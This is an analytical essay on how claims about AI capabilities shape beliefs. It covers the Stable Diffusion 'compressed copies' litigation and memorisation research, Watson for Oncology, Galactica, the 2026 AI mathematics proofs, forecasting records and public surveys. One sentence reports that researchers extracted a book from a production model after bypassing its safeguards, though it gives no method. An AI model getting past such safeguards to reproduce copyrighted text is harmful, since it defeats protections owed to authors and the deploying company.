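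Judge William Orrick had dismissed an early version of this theory in October 2023 and told the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". By August 2024 he thought they had done so. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he cited Mostaque's remark and academic papers in which researchers had got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training images.

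The remark could have legal consequences before anyone had decided whether it was true, because at this stage of a US lawsuit a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would then have a plausible case. Runway, another defendant, asked Orrick to consider the full text of three of the papers, but he declined because the two sides disputed what the papers meant. Although this is normal procedure, it meant that the remark counted in the artists' favour before the court had considered any limits on the research findings.

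Lawyers' summaries differ on how much the order settled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* called it "a very big win" for the artists and reported that the theory of compressed copies had survived. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman stressed how little the artists needed to show at this stage, and his discussion of Stability AI focused on the claim that it had induced others to infringe. The order supports both readings, because Orrick let the theory go forward but wrote that he did not need to rule on every version of it yet. He left the evidence for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the facts justify a trial.

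Orrick also dismissed some claims for good. The artists had accused the companies of stripping signatures and other copyright information from their pictures. He rejected this claim because the artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion ever produced an image identical to one of theirs. The only identical copies in the complaint were of other people's images.

The chief executive of Midjourney, which runs a rival image generator, had publicised a list of about 4,700 artists to show which styles its program could produce. Orrick also allowed five of those artists to argue that the list misled customers into thinking they had endorsed the product.

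On 28 September 2026 Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and he has set no trial date. That hearing will be the first on whether the evidence supports Mostaque's description, more than four and a half years after the plaintiffs filed the lawsuit.

### How much a model memorises

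Simple arithmetic shows that the description can't be literally true. Going from 100,000 gigabytes to two is a ratio of 50,000 to 1, whereas the phone photo in Conklin's example shrank by about 8 to 1 as a JPEG. If there were two billion images, they averaged 50 kilobytes each, and the file has room for

2 × 10⁹ bytes / 2 × 10⁹ images = 1 byte per image.

One byte can distinguish only 256 possibilities. Giving each of two billion images its own number would take 31 bits per image, or almost four bytes. The artists' complaint puts the full dataset at five billion images, which would leave less than half a byte for each. A user's written prompt adds some information, but it does not specify a picture in detail. No method could fit all of those images into that file in recognisable form.

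The arithmetic shows that a model can't store every image, but the model could still store some because it need not divide its capacity evenly. A thousand images at 50 kilobytes each would take up 50 megabytes, a fortieth of the file.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They chose the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. They then generated 500 new images from each one's caption. They found 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 training images they tried. Most of the copied images had appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

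*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) used a looser standard that also counts copied objects and backgrounds. About 1.9% of the images generated from randomly chosen captions closely matched something in a sample of 12 million training images. The true rate may be higher, because the search covered only a small part of the training data.

The artists' complaint claims much more than this research shows. In a passage that Sookman quotes, their lawyers alleged that one version of Stable Diffusion could reproduce protected parts of every one of the artists' registered works in the dataset, partly because Carlini had shown that the model could emit copies of training images. His experiment found copies of some images, which does not support a claim about every work. Mostaque's "any" would support that claim if true, which helps explain why the remark is so useful to the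 artists.

Researchers have measured memorisation more precisely in language models. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce the next 50 exactly. They often counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one half. This is a demanding test, because the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%:

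0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5.

Such a passage compresses to only one bit, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1. An ordinary passage of the same length would take 150 bits at a perplexity of 8.

By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book but 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. Results also vary between models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. That gap partly reflects the companies' safeguards, so 4% is not an estimate of how much GPT-4.1 had stored.

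A rough calculation shows how a model can contain whole books and still be far too small for its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They worked with fairly small models, but if the figure holds for one with 70 billion parameters, its capacity is

70 × 10⁹ × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 32 × 10⁹ bytes,

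or 32 gigabytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, come to 60,000 gigabytes. The model could hold one part in 1,900 of that, yet a novel takes up less than a megabyte.

The law professor Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls the comparison with compressed files "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, by rules its designers chose in advance. Memorisation in a language model is uneven and hard to predict, though repeated works are more likely to survive. Readers therefore cannot infer from the word "compression" how much of a particular work remains. Sag also argues that memorised material matters to the fair use defence only if it reaches the model's output.

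The opposing view comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books. According to a transcript of a May 2025 hearing that Sag quotes, the authors' expert held that training compresses a book's expression into the model, so the use is not transformative (roughly, it does not put the work to a new purpose). In the transcript, this is compared to a ZIP file that loses some of its contents, but ZIP compression loses nothing. The authors' argument doesn't depend on that comparison, though, because if most of a book can be recovered from a model, it makes little difference to the author that other books can't.

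Orrick's order gives the artists some support here, because he wrote that a work could be present in a model as a mathematical representation, much as a film remains a film on videotape or disc. But Sag's objection is still strong against any argument about all the training images. The artists want to represent everyone whose copyrighted work the companies used for training. Their claim that the companies copied images to train the model could apply to that whole group, but the evidence so far suggests that the finished model contains recognisable copies of relatively few works.

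European courts have reached different conclusions about whether AI models store the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in a case brought by Getty Images, that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce the photographs. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. Both rulings were open to appeal. Models retain much more of some works than of others, which helps explain the different outcomes.

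### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson system beat two champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company soon used the name for medical products. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, developed Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for cancer patients. IBM promoted the system largely by citing how much text it had processed. In a February 2013 press release, the company said Watson had "ingested" more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages from 42 journals and clinical trials. In later releases, IBM put the total at nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals.

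The specific numbers in these coverage claims may well have been right. The problem was that the claims would naturally lead a reader to assume the system worked out its advice from all those pages.

Hospitals in several countries bought IBM's Watson for Oncology. STAT, a health news site, reported in September 2017 that several dozen hospitals were using the system and paying between $200 and $1,000 per patient. IBM put the number of hospitals at 230 in 2018. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, worked with IBM on a separate adviser based on Watson and shelved it after spending $62 million, according to a university audit.

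The claim about reading can't explain all of these purchases. Some hospitals wanted access to Memorial Sloan Kettering's expertise, and others probably wanted to advertise that they used AI. But IBM had no clinical trial to show them, and STAT could find no study showing that the system improved patients' health. Buyers were therefore relying on the reputation of the two institutions and on descriptions of the material fed into the system.

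STAT's reporters found that the advice came mainly from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had trained the system to recommend the treatments they preferred. The system used the literature mostly to find articles to display in support. In July 2018 STAT published details from internal IBM presentations that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The doctors had used hypothetical patients for much of the training, with 635 cases for lung cancer and as few as 106 for ovarian cancer. Those cases were a much better guide to what the system could do than the 15 million pages. In one hypothetical case, a man was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. IBM and the hospital knew of no patient harmed by the system's advice.

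Studies found that Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied widely. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its treatment options with cancer specialists' decisions for 638 breast cancer patients at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Watson and the specialists agreed in 73% of cases at first, and in 93% after the specialists reconsidered the cases with more recent knowledge. In a Chinese study, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer.

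Low agreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since Chinese hospitals often use different drugs for stomach cancer than American ones, but it suggests that Watson reflected the practice of one New York hospital more than the world's medical literature. High agreement is hard to interpret too. A system that always agrees with the specialists adds little in a hospital that already has them, though it might be valuable in one without them.

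IBM later stopped selling the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to an investment firm. People still cite Watson as a warning about medical AI. It is a good warning about buying a system because of how much text it has processed, but it has little bearing on what language models can do for patients now, because doctors built Watson's preferences by hand from a few hundred cases per cancer and current models learn very differently.

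### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. In the accompanying paper, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues introduced it as a model that "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". Its training data included 48 million papers, as well as textbooks, lecture notes, and records of chemical compounds and proteins. Visitors to the public website could ask it to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Meta was thus claiming both that the model covered a wide range of scientific knowledge and that it understood it.

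Forty-eight million papers is not all of science. Khabsa and Giles had estimated in 2014 that at least 114 million scholarly documents in English were available on the web. Meta's web page contained both the promise and a warning, partly in capital letters, never to follow a language model's advice without checking it.

Many scientists tested the promise themselves, because they could try the model. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew and reported that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Others got it to write a history of bears in space and an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. It also attributed invented papers to real researchers. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days but left the model available for download.

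Galactica was nevertheless a good model for its time. It scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3, and 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model. The paper also clearly showed the weakness that caused the most trouble. Given a passage from a paper and asked which work it cited, the largest version of Galactica was right about 37% of the time. The claim that Galactica "can store scientific knowledge" was true in the sense that the model had retained a great deal, but users could not reliably get the right item back.

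OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration. ChatGPT also invented references, yet it became one of the fastest-growing products in history. One reason may be that OpenAI had promised less, so people saw false answers as flaws in an experiment rather than as evidence against a claim about science. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT with human feedback to be more helpful and to refuse some requests. Its first users were mostly members of the public trying it for fun, whereas many of Galactica's were experts testing it on their own subjects. The two launches differ in too many ways to show how much the wording of the companies' claims mattered.

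Galactica's users found its problems much faster than Watson's buyers found Watson's. A hospital had to sign a contract before it could test Watson on its patients, while anyone with a browser could test Galactica in a minute. Meta still made a grand claim, but open access left little time for anyone to make an expensive decision because of it. The quick reaction also had a drawback, because someone who remembered only the bears and the crushed glass could have concluded that language models had nothing to offer science.

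### The 2026 mathematics announcements

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reported that the company called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship. The problem is, in effect, whether a smooth flow of fluid always stays smooth. The same month, "Why would you ruin your career?" in *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and found a proof that it does not, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows this kind of answer.

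This claim differs from the other three because it concerns a single theorem, so its meaning is definite and other people can examine the proof. OpenAI had also credited Astra with ten earlier results, each of which solved or advanced a "long-standing open problem", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Supporters and critics then treated these specific results as evidence for or against much broader claims about machine intelligence.

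Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *MIT Technology Review* published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", a column by Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In the Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？*, they ask whether the public is witnessing a series of breakthroughs that will change civilisation or just marketing. They object to terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which they think make products seem powerful and shift responsibility away from the companies.

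According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their column, Gebru and Bender write that mathematicians were impressed by OpenAI's announcement about Astra but later found the results less new than they had seemed. Some mathematicians accused the company of plagiarism and denied that Astra had made a deep intellectual breakthrough. The column also cites a statement by hundreds of mathematicians warning that AI companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate. In that summary, neither the columnists nor the mathematicians they cite call the proofs wrong.

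The Ukrainian summary of the warning appeared within a day, the Japanese edition within two, and Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), on 28 September. A sceptical claim can also grow stronger as it spreads. The introduction to the Japanese edition describes the mathematical results as less novel than they appeared. But according to a three-point summary just above the text, credited to the AI model Claude 3, expert checks have repeatedly shown the reality to be very different from the companies' claims. A reader who saw only that summary could easily have concluded that the proofs had failed.

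They had not failed. The Navier–Stokes proof is computer-checked, meaning that a program has verified every step from the axioms to the conclusion. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but they do not have to trust the company or the model that found the proof. The effect on a sceptical reader should be very large. Take the earlier example, with a starting belief of 20% and a 90% chance that a company with the real thing would announce it. If a company without a real proof could get a false one past the checker one time in a thousand, the probability that the proof is real becomes

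(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 99.6%.

OpenAI's motives matter little here. Gebru and Bender note that mathematics and programming are convenient fields for developers because a computer can check the answers. They are right, and that is a good reason to be careful about generalising to other fields. But this checking also makes results in mathematics harder to fake than a claim that a model understands medicine or biology.

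### Credit, originality and generality

The dispute over credit is serious but separate. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced the model, *Live Science* reported. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

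If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI owes him and Alpöge credit for the central idea, and the result is weaker evidence that its model can come up with such ideas unaided. The model would still have turned a promising approach into a complete proof, solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. If OpenAI is right, the model came up with the idea and completed the proof. Either way, the theorem is true and the system could do far more than "just marketing" suggests.

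Buckmaster was one of OpenAI's main critics, but his complaint is hard to read as doubt about AI, because he later used the same kind of technology to go further. In November 2026, he and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity".

On 6 October OpenAI released a broad range of further results from an internal model. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, makes a better sceptical argument in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, where he accepts the results and asks what follows from them. He complained that the company had not explained its procedure, how it trained the model or how often the model failed. Given how little the company had disclosed, he wrote, the system might be a step towards general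 AI, or it might depend on automatic checking and have "no generality whatsoever".

The missing failure rate matters a great deal for any use outside mathematics. A model that produced 300 correct proofs might have made 400 attempts or 30,000, a success rate of 75% or 1%. Mathematicians get 300 theorems either way, because the checker rejects the failures. An oncologist has no program that can reject bad treatment plans, so a system that was right 1% of the time would be useless and dangerous. A company that published its model's failure rate would help outsiders judge how far the ability might extend.

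AI's ability to prove theorems had been developing before that September. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) placed the turning point in the summer of 2025 and quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt's view that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer". Others who had looked at some of the earlier results expected less. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, a post in Marcus's newsletter, includes a prediction that AI-assisted mathematics would probably rely on smaller, cheaper models built for the subject and on better supporting software. It also suggests that one company's experiment might have had more to do with marketing. The Navier–Stokes proof instead came from a model more capable than OpenAI's flagship, although the thousands of agents working together fit the prediction about supporting software.

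In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes how some sceptics avoid changing their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed that an AI solving a Millennium Problem would be a reason to panic. Now that one has, he complains, people say that no one ever doubted it and name some other achievement that would impress them. He has a point, but moving the standard is sometimes reasonable. Someone who chose the Millennium Problems in 2006 as a test of general intelligence may have learned since then that a system can pass it and still fail at other things. That person should still expect much more of AI in mathematics than before.

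The practical consequences of the sceptics' warnings are harder to trace than those of IBM's promises. No published record connects the column to a particular law, purchase or funding decision. Its advice that policymakers rely more on specialists than on press releases was sound. But the column also classed the mathematical results as hype, and a reader who took that as a forecast would have been wrong within two weeks. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that the October release included a way to multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey noted that most experts had believed n log n was the limit.

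At a briefing in Spain that September, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras called human-like descriptions of AI a "marketing ploy" that exaggerates the technology to investors, customers and the public, according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). He may be right about why companies choose such words, but the proofs were better evidence of what the models could do in mathematics.

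## Whether beliefs run above or below what AI can do

If grand claims inflate people's beliefs about AI, one might expect those beliefs to exceed what AI can do. Checking this requires a belief precise enough to be wrong and a measurement to compare it with. Most opinion polls lack both, but scored forecasts have them.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that the general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly expected too much, though not by a lot. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

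| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
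| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters about FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecast missed by even more. He had not expected 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. His median revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be too high.

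He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard tests. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% two years after the first score, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling was the more accurate assumption at low scores, though it has to stop before 100%.

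The order of the groups is consistent with people discounting companies' claims too heavily. It is also consistent with superforecasters ignoring the claims and assuming that things change slowly, which is usually a good rule in geopolitics. The underestimation doesn't show that announcements have no inflating effect. They could have raised everyone's forecasts but still left them too low, in which case the hype made people more accurate.

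Other evidence also suggests that people underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, including several on AI. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading, and superforecasters again underestimated them the most. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from the institute's regular LEAP panel, reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of American adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

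### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Forecasters look much more accurate in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close, but the best known score was then 66.3%. The only clear miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

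The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts depended on when people made them. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores. In this case, people who believed a company's announcement made better forecasts, probably because it included a score on a test that others had designed.

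Forecasters' errors also differ between benchmarks and wider measures. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's comparison relies heavily on benchmarks, which may partly explain his verdict. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

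A sample of bold predictions gives nearly the opposite result, with most overestimating how fast AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four predicted that, by dates that have now passed, AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents.

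Five predictions are a small sample, and people usually remember a prediction because it was extreme. Marking each one as a hit or a miss also hides the size of the error, because a chief executive who is six months early gets the same mark as one who is wrong by decades.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, is a better test of optimism because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At the lower rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. This overestimate is small compared with the typical AI researcher's error of 28 years on mathematics. The scenario also underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38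 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Revenue is a poor measure of what AI can do because it also depends on prices, marketing and how many customers have heard of the product. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* has the same limitation, because it checks a prominent critic's forecasts against company accounts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% the following year. He was wrong about Meta's business, but its advertising sales are weak evidence of what AI can do.

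Six years after 352 AI scientists were surveyed on when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found their forecasts about right. The more recent underestimates therefore seem to come from progress speeding up, and they could turn into overestimates if it slowed. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that since 2024 most people have expected too little of AI on hard tests with checkable answers, while some of the most prominent predictions about jobs and the economy came too early.

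### What people think a chatbot is doing

People who make forecasts are usually well informed. To find out what the public believes about today's chatbots, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyzes their data and reports what respondents thought an AI system does when someone asks it something.

| What the system is doing | Share of adults |
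|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

Nearly half thus chose the error that a coverage claim would encourage, since a model that "contains" all of a subject sounds like a database that looks up answers. But the survey can't show that such claims caused the error. Many people may have applied what they know about search engines. Experience with chatbots did not seem to help, as 44% of regular users chose the database and 27% the correct answer.

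Fewer people were wrong about training, although most still were. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. A person can know that a model learned from a lot of text and still believe that it looks up its answers in that text.

Believing that a chatbot is a database could lead people to overestimate or underestimate it. A database doesn't invent information, so someone with this belief has little reason to check a chatbot's answers. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means inventing information, and users did slightly worse than non-users (49% compared with 52%). A database also can't produce anything that nobody has put into it, so the same person would have had no reason to expect a chatbot to prove a new theorem.

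The answer that the researchers counted as correct, "guessing what words should come next," can also mislead. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "just autocomplete" confuses how developers first train a model with what a finished product can do. Many products also search the web, read documents and run other programs, so a chatbot sometimes does look things up, though not in a store of exact answers. Lin advises asking where a particular system keeps or finds its information. Adults who chose the word-guessing answer had a better picture of the model than those who chose the database, but they could easily conclude that it can't do much.

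Polls on trust are harder to compare with the facts. In a 2024 poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often factual. That was too pessimistic even then, by any ordinary meaning of "often", unless respondents were mainly expressing dislike. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), most respondents reported at least some trust in what language models told them across a range of topics. That could be too much, too little or the right amount, depending on the topic and the model.

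Polls of worry and approval don't measure beliefs about ability. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of US adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. People might give either answer because they think AI is alarmingly capable, or because they think it makes too many mistakes for the jobs companies give it. The survey came closer to measuring beliefs about ability when it asked the roughly half of adults who never use chatbots why they don't. Most gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

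### Trusting today's answers and doubting next year's models

Judging whether a model's answer is right is different from predicting how much better the next model will be, and people can err in opposite directions on the two. For example, someone can believe a false answer today and still be far too pessimistic about what AI will do next year.

Chatbots can give a wrong answer with complete confidence when they don't know the right one. How often this happens depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and all their guesses on the other 50 are wrong. If one model guesses on half of those 50, a third of its answers are wrong. If the other guesses on only a tenth of them, 9% of its answers are wrong. A user who judged the two models by how much they know would think them equally reliable.

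Users are not good at noticing such errors themselves. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to argue for the right answer in the early conversations and others to argue for the wrong one.

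When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. The researchers treat these last two rates as equal, so participants had failed to detect the bad advice but had not come to prefer it. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

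The questions were deliberately tricky. People in a trial run got 47% of them right, no better than chance, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot against. Real chatbots are also right far more often than the ones in the experiment, so trusting them by default makes more sense than it did there. The result applies best to the questions people most want help with, where they can't judge the answer and may never learn whether it was correct.

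Labels can raise expectations too. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 people point and click with an ordinary computer mouse. Participants expected to do significantly better when the researchers falsely told them that AI was assisting the mouse, but their results did not improve. The study was small, but it is one of the few to directly compare people's expectations after a false claim with their actual results.

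A disclaimer beside an AI's answer may not correct mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in information from AI, and some participants took them as a sign of honesty. One participant trusted the AI more because it seemed aware of its limits. However, the study's measure of how much the disclaimers influenced people looks unreliable, because it averaged 3.11 with a banner at the top of the page and 3.12 with no disclaimer.

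Predicting AI progress requires different evidence from judging what current models can do. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, and people could not have predicted that from an accurate list of the mistakes models made at the start. Similarly, an accountant who catches a chatbot inventing a tax rule learns to check its work but still doesn't know whether next year's model will make the same mistake. Some of the national security officials surveyed in 2026 had seen people around them make both errors.

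The two errors can also lead to each other. A person who trusts a chatbot too much and then finds a serious mistake may decide that the whole technology is a fraud and stop paying attention just as it improves.

### The dangers of underclaiming

Researchers can spread low expectations themselves. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language technology researchers had reacted to hype by making false or misleading claims about the limits of their best systems. He based this on how papers cited one another.

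One of his cases is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading test and found that leading systems failed badly. On one version of the altered test, the best system they studied scored 39. A 2019 model scored 69, which halved the gap to a perfect score. Later papers nevertheless cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. In a sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, none covered a model newer than summer 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018.

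Such delays are often reasonable because careful analysis takes time. But a reader who compares the successes of new models with the failures of old ones will think the successes are flukes. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. A three-year delay would be even more misleading now. In September 2026, it would have meant judging AI by a model from 2023, before any model had scored above 2% on FrontierMath.

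Bowman also criticised tests that researchers build from questions a model has already got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made entirely of them, so the score alone doesn't measure its ability. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) similarly argues that trick questions can distract people from good results in ordinary use and lead them to miss chances to benefit from AI.

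Bowman's main argument was that researchers who understate what AI can do can lose influence over how it is used. Suppose researchers tell a company that its system for screening job applicants understands nothing and is biased. If the company can see that the system works well for its own purposes, it will doubt the first claim and may then ignore the second, which is true and matters more. Bowman also argued that governments that believe AI is weak will be slow to prepare for its risks. To prevent this, he proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

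The examples show underclaiming in some research papers, but not how common it was or whether it changed what companies and governments believed. Bowman thought hype was probably worse in company publicity and the media. His advice would have been just as useful in 2026 to readers of sceptical columns about the mathematics announcements.

### The cost of claims that fail

*Understanding the problem of hype* argues that hype deprives people of the information they need to make sound decisions, which can lead to poor health choices and wasted investment. If hype also leads audiences to distrust its source, they may ignore that source when it is right.

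The method used earlier for a single claim shows how large this effect should be. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, claiming an ability its model lacks 10% of the time, or careless, doing so 60% of the time. With a starting belief of 20% that the model has the ability, a claim should raise that belief to 39%. If the claim turns out to be false, the chance that the company is careless rises to

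0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%,

and its next claim, about a different ability with the same starting chance, should raise belief from 20% to only 30%. Some loss of credibility is therefore rational. The penalty belongs mainly to the company that made the false claim, however, and a reader who applies it equally to every developer will underestimate the careful ones.

In this example, true claims do not repair the damage, because careful and careless companies are equally likely to make them. It does help when a company admits that its model lacks an ability. Some evidence suggests that audiences respond this way. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticised their own work gained credibility with the public. However, earlier studies of how people react to scientific reforms had mixed results, and trust fell in one of them.

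There is little evidence that failed AI claims lower people's later beliefs about what AI can do. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment, in which 260 people planned a trip with what appeared to be an AI assistant. Some descriptions of the assistant suggested great competence, such as a shrewd executive, and others very little, such as a toddler. A hidden person wrote the replies without knowing which description the researchers had used.

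Participants found the assistant easier to use and were more willing to adopt it when its description suggested low competence. In a separate study, people who had not yet tried an assistant preferred the ones that sounded more competent. A grand claim may therefore attract users and then disappoint them. It also led people to underestimate an assistant that was as capable as a human. But the researchers measured opinions of one assistant after one use, not whether people would believe the next company's announcement.

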